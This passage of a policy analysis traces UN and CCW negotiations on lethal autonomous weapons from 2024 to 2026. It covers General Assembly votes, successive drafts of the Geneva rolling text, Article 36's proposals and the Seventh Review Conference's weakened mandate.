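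Most of the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) summarizes and reproduces what others wrote, but the conclusions are Guterres's own. He called for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit systems that no human controls or oversees "and that cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. Read literally, the "and" would exempt a system that had no human oversight but could comply with the law, whereas Article 36 would ban any system that did not allow meaningful human control. Guterres came closer to Article 36's position when he described the autonomous targeting of people as "a moral line that must not be crossed".

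The report gave supporters of a treaty a reason to ask for more that autumn, and some hoped for a formal step towards negotiations. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution provided for two days of informal talks in New York on the report, "in full complementarity with" the Geneva group. It also took note of Guterres's calls for a two-tier treaty, but did not endorse them.

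Human Rights Watch attributed the lack of a negotiating mandate to a small number of states, "notably the United States". Article 36 said the talks lasted only two days because opponents of any discussion outside the CCW had pushed hard for a limit. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that Kmentt regretted how short the talks were and that they lacked a clearer focus on regulation.

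Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) argued that the weakened text showed why the issue needed a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". But the Assembly was already such a forum, since the United States had no veto there and Austria could have put a negotiating mandate to the vote. A mandate would probably have lost many of the 166, perhaps including most of NATO, and a treaty process that started with a narrow majority would have looked weak. Austria preferred a smaller step that more states would support. This suggests that the consensus rule was only part of the campaign's problem. Many governments that wanted rules were not yet willing to defy their allies or the main military powers to get them.

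Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Fiji had all signed the 2022 statement but now abstained, as did Poland and Ukraine. Article 36 suggested that some governments feared war and wanted to keep their military options open, which seems very likely for countries close to Russia.

### The New York consultations

The talks took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Of the 96 states that attended, at least two dozen had not joined the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). After an opening session and a briefing by the chair of the Geneva group, delegates discussed Guterres's report. They then took up legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions in turn, mostly in sessions introduced by experts. They finished by discussing the regional conferences that governments had held on autonomous weapons.

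The new participants and the wider agenda changed the discussion. In Geneva, delegates had mostly discussed humanitarian law, but in New York the governments of Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland raised the right to life, which also binds police and border guards in peacetime. Malawi warned that biased algorithms could lead to killing on the basis of skin colour or gender. Austria worried that machines reacting to one another could escalate a crisis faster than people could stop it. It also wanted any treaty to prevent governments from evading the rules through "nominal human input". Article 36 had described much the same danger in its example of a person at the fire button.

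Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, reports strong support for a treaty from most states and civil society groups. It is less clear how many wanted to ban anti-personnel systems. Acheson first says "several" participants supported a ban on systems that can target people or that escape meaningful human control, but later says "most" believed that only a ban on systems that can target people would respect human rights. Human Rights Watch reports that most of those calling for a treaty wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems, so the lower estimate of support for an anti-personnel ban is safer. Even Austria called for a ban on systems that target people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". Article 36 holds that all systems that target people do this, but a government could accept Austria's wording and claim that its own system did not.

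A few delegations said states only needed to apply existing law faithfully. Speakers also disagreed about how to remedy bias. A researcher from the UN's disarmament institute suggested larger and more inclusive datasets. Acheson objected that this would give armies and police even more information about people who had not consented. Better data might reduce one kind of error, but it would not address the objection that machines should not select people as targets.

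The sharpest dispute was over the meeting itself. Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States objected to a parallel track, and Australia delivered its warning on behalf of the 21. All of the 21 except Poland had signed Austria's statement in 2022, so that coalition had split once states had to choose a forum. Egypt replied that technology had moved much faster than diplomacy and asked whether the Geneva group was chasing a moving target with an outdated mandate. Brazil complained that states in multilateral bodies now acted as if each had a veto, even over agendas.

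Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) records that Article 36 spoke twice, once after the Geneva chair's briefing and once in the session on technology. Before the meeting, it had urged delegates to go beyond expressing concern about ethics and human rights and discuss the rules needed to address those concerns, starting with a ban on anti-personnel systems. Some did, and others proposed help for victims, environmental clean-up and measures against bias. But under resolution 79/62 the consultations were meant to improve understanding, and they gave no one a mandate to turn these ideas into a draft.

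Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots asked in *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* for another meeting in New York and a resolution that would aim for treaty negotiations in 2026.

### "With a view to future negotiations"

It got neither in resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. The Assembly only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and put the subject on its agenda for the following year. Its main request was that the parties to the CCW work towards completing the "set of elements for an instrument" that the expert group was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations".

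Supporters of a treaty could cite that phrase in Geneva because it linked the group's work to negotiations. But it set no date or venue for them and left unclear whether the "instrument" would be legally binding, the same ambiguity that had failed to satisfy the United States in 2021. Since the request went to the CCW parties, any one of them could still refuse.

| Resolution | Date | For | Against | Abstained | Main result |
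|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 78/241 | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on the views of states and others |
| 79/62 | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Two days of informal talks in New York |
| 80/57 | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | A call to complete the Geneva draft elements |

The United States had worked to weaken the 2024 resolution but had neither voted against it nor abstained. In 2025 it voted no, along with Russia, Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea, even though the Assembly was sending the work back to the body that the United States (2025) had described in October as "the best forum" for it. The reference to future negotiations may have been enough to cause the objection. American policy had also changed more broadly. The United States supported a separate resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, arguing that it might lead to "a global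 governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects that vote with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

India abstained in 2024 but voted yes in 2025. In its explanation of vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and said it still considered the CCW the appropriate forum. It also stressed that the expert group was working by consensus and had not decided what kind of instrument its elements would form. A government that voted for all three resolutions had supported a report, a short meeting and further work in Geneva. It had not promised to negotiate a treaty, ban any weapon or accept a majority decision. The 164 votes therefore do not measure support for a treaty. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch counted more than 120 countries in favour of one,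 some of which wanted to negotiate only in Geneva.

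## How much of the design entered the Geneva draft

While the General Assembly voted on resolutions, the expert group in Geneva worked on a text. In 2023 the parties to the CCW had asked it to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without specifying whether that instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, collected the elements in a draft that he kept revising, which diplomats call the rolling text. It included many of Article 36's rules on how armies may use autonomous weapons, but not Article 36's explicit ban on anti-personnel systems. Later versions presented the rules mostly as recommendations.

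### Several meanings of "two-tier"

Governments that disagreed on most other points could support a "two-tier approach" because the phrase leaves open which weapons would be banned. Article 36 and the ICRC want a treaty that bans all systems that target people and all systems too unpredictable to control.

In draft articles in 2023, the United States, Australia and several allies proposed banning only weapons that humanitarian law already forbids, such as those that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects users cannot anticipate and control. France and Germany proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. Other European states later joined their proposals. Neither approach depended on a treaty, and the United States opposed one.

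The proposals differ on the sentry gun in Article 36's leaflet. Article 36 would ban the gun's automatic mode everywhere. Under the American draft, an army could probably use that mode on a fenced strip of border that no civilians enter. The French and German proposal would probably allow this too, if an officer ordered the gun's activation and was responsible for the result. Few armies want a weapon outside their chain of command, so the proposal's sponsors would have given up little by banning such weapons.

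Delegates were still using "two-tier" just as loosely in September 2026. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland wanted the draft to keep "the essential logic of the two-tier approach", and the US delegate thought the draft kept it well.

### The rules in three drafts

Article 36 commented in detail on two versions of the rolling text from the expert group (GGE on LAWS). Its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* reproduces the first version in full. The group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 was much weaker.

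| Subject | July 2024 | November 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems that "select and engage" a target | Systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" | Systems that "identify, select, and engage" |
| Operation without human control | Banned | Banned | No separate ban; control "is needed" |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | States "must" set them | Listed among the rules | States "should" set them |
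| Understanding the system | Testing and training | No clear duty on users | States "should" ensure it |
| Systems that target people | No rule | Use only against objects that are military by nature | States "should" restrict use to "military objects" |

Article 36 welcomed the July description of an autonomous weapons system, apart from the word "lethal". The description also covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, so it would have included Article 36's example of the person at the fire button. The December draft dropped that clause and required a weapon to perform all three functions. If an operator marks a group of vehicles and the weapon chooses which to strike, a government could argue that the weapon selects targets but does not identify them.

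The ban on operation without human control changed most. In July 2024 the draft prohibited systems "that operate without appropriate control or human judgement", much as Article 36 had proposed. In a February 2025 briefing, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, Article 36 still found a "two-tier structure of positive obligation and prohibition" in the next version. By December 2025 human judgement and control was only "needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and states "should" ensure it. The remaining bans covered weapons and attacks that humanitarian law already forbids, so the prohibited tier, which had started close to Article 36's design, was now close to the American draft articles.

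The limits on use survived better. The December draft listed the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, largely the controls that Article 36 in 2013 had found in existing military practice. Under the draft, states "should" also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during an operation. This would address Article 36's worry about a target profile that changes after activation, but a state could ignore a "should" without breaking the rule. Another clause required states to take these measures "into account" when designing and using weapons, but not to follow them.

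### Two gaps

In the February 2025 briefing, Article 36 named two major omissions. One was a clear duty on users to understand a system and what it might do in the setting where they use it. The December draft partly supplied this duty with a provision that states should ensure that the relevant people understand a system's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, through realistic testing and training for operators and commanders.

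This recommendation was in a list of what states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group's March session, asked the group to delete those words because the coalition wanted the text to become a binding instrument. In September the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, weakened the passage instead. He explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording would ensure only that the system "can be understood". An army could meet that standard by providing a clear manual, even if the commander never read it.

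Article 36 also complained that the draft did not deal seriously with systems that target people. The November version would have limited targets to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, which Article 36 recognised as an attempt to address the problem. In December the phrase became "military objects". Read literally, this limits targets to objects and so rules out every anti-personnel system. But the draft gave the protection of civilians as the purpose, and humanitarian law has no category of "military objects", only military objectives. A government that wanted to keep its sentry guns could argue that the clause did not apply to the targeting of soldiers, and the clause was only a recommendation in any case.

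The December draft also recommended measures to prevent "unintended bias". Article 36 had argued in 2024 that looking for bias in data sets was too weak a response and that only a ban on targeting people would be enough.

### Does existing law suffice?

Russia and the United States argued that new binding rules were unnecessary because humanitarian law already governs every weapon. On this view, the group could restate the law and recommend good practice but should keep the two separate. In September 2026, the US delegate asked that the text state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle.

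This explains much of the change from "must" to "should", and also the loss of one paragraph. Under that paragraph in the December version, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while in den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already had. He found no acceptable verb and deleted the paragraph, which Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted.

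Article 36 accepts that restating the law is useful, but only as a basis for more specific rules, because the law does not clearly answer the questions these weapons raise. One is how large an area and how long a period a single attack may cover.

A commander might release a weapon to search a province for armoured vehicles for a week. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and the definition sets no limit on time or area. The Protocol forbids an army to bombard a town by treating several separate military targets there as one. It also requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. These rules exclude the most reckless versions of the commander's plan, and the duty to call off an attack suggests that somebody has to keep watching. But the bombardment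 rule applies only where civilians are concentrated and does not mention time, and the Protocol does not specify how often anyone must check.

The answer therefore depends on what counts as one attack. If every strike is a separate attack, the commander must judge each one and can hardly do so a week ahead, but if the whole search is one attack, a single judgement at the start might be enough. Both readings are arguable, so Article 36 is right that the law leaves this open. The United States has also never ratified the Protocol, although it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. Article 36's proposal does not include a number either, but it would require a person to set a limit, which would rule out treating an open-ended search as one attack.

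### Article 36's own influence

Article 36 circulated its 2024 comments informally to help delegations prepare their talking points. This kind of influence is hard to trace because diplomats rarely say who suggested a line to them, but the drafts offer some evidence. In February 2025 Article 36 objected that "an integrated combination" of weapons and components might imply that they all had to be in one physical unit. By December the phrase had become "functionally integrated combination", which largely meets the objection. Other delegations may have raised the same point.

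The limits on use are a more important match, and Article 36 had argued for them before formal talks began. But it had taken them from existing military practice, and even Russia had acknowledged in 2021 that such limits could help. The draft's phrase "duration, geographical scope and scale" is closer to the ICRC's recommendations than to Article 36's usual "area and duration". Article 36 noted that the July description of these weapons broadly matched the ICRC's. It attributed the rule that users must be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects to the draft articles of Australia and its partners.

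Article 36's vocabulary had mixed success. The ICRC uses "target profile", but the December draft contains neither that term nor "meaningful human control". Article 36 very likely helped shape how diplomats understood the problem, but there is little evidence that it put any particular rule into the text. The ban that it and the ICRC both supported failed, despite the ICRC's much greater standing.

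### Growing support for a shrinking text

In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 states, that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to begin these within the CCW. A year later the number of supporting states had reached 76, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, Stop Killer Robots' monitoring project. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, or 55 per cent of its 128 parties. The project counted both individual and group statements, and an African Group statement in March 2026 added many of the new states.

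Some of the 76 had not explicitly asked for a legally binding instrument. All had expressed support for versions of the text that were under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, when the group's last session opened. The text changed considerably that week.

On Thursday, 3 September, agreement looked close. Canada, France and South Korea could accept in den Bosch's latest revision as it stood, and Australia and Japan broadly supported it. Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Russia welcomed the revision but wanted more "fine-tuning", and the US delegate described the remaining legal work as "a technical exercise".

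According to a Washington Post report relayed by NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), American and Russian diplomats then removed requirements that systems be "predictable" and "reliable" and that users consider ethics. They did this behind closed doors over about fifteen hours. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the diplomatic presence of other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

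The newspaper's three sources also said that the two countries had removed a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Taken literally, this rule would have banned most autonomous weapons, because by definition nobody checks their targets. The December draft had contained a milder requirement for a human assessment of legal obligations, and the sources may have meant a later version of that.

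Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that diplomats still doubted on the last day that the group would agree. The group adopted its report by consensus that same day. In August 2024, Article 36 had correctly predicted that states would weaken the text, but it had also predicted that they would probably fail to agree on it.

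Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls the report "a significant diplomatic breakthrough" because states had agreed on a set of elements for the first time, but judges its description of the weapons a mixed success. The report now describes them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with "loss of life" as the result. Article 36 had opposed including lethality in the description, and the December draft had at least stated that a system was not excluded for having non-lethal uses. In another respect, the new wording may be very broad. Sari points out that it covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together", so a sensor in a military network might count as part of a weapon, and need a weapons review, just because it could feed data to one.

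In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but found it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That judgement was reasonable, since negotiators could have restored what the experts had lost, but the Review Conference first had to authorise negotiations.

### The Seventh Review Conference

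The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. The fullest account of the week is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter report openly sympathetic to the treaty's supporters. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

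By Thursday evening, delegations had bracketed every operative part of the proposal, meaning that none had consensus. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Another disputed sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", which brought the American and Russian argument into the mandate.

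On Friday the talks continued behind closed doors and into the night. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" in stages. They first offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", a phrase close to the opening of the CCW's full title, "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By half past three the text contained neither, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

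The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026). A later CCW meeting could adopt the result as a binding protocol, but only if no state objects. AFP described the decision as opening a path to an international agreement in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

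In 2021 the Sixth Review Conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Five years later the Geneva mandate kept "elaborate" but went somewhat further, replacing "possible measures" with an instrument. "Elaborate" can also cover drafting a treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. Because that mandate specified a convention and the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument, losing "protocol" on Friday night probably mattered more than losing "negotiate" a few hours later.
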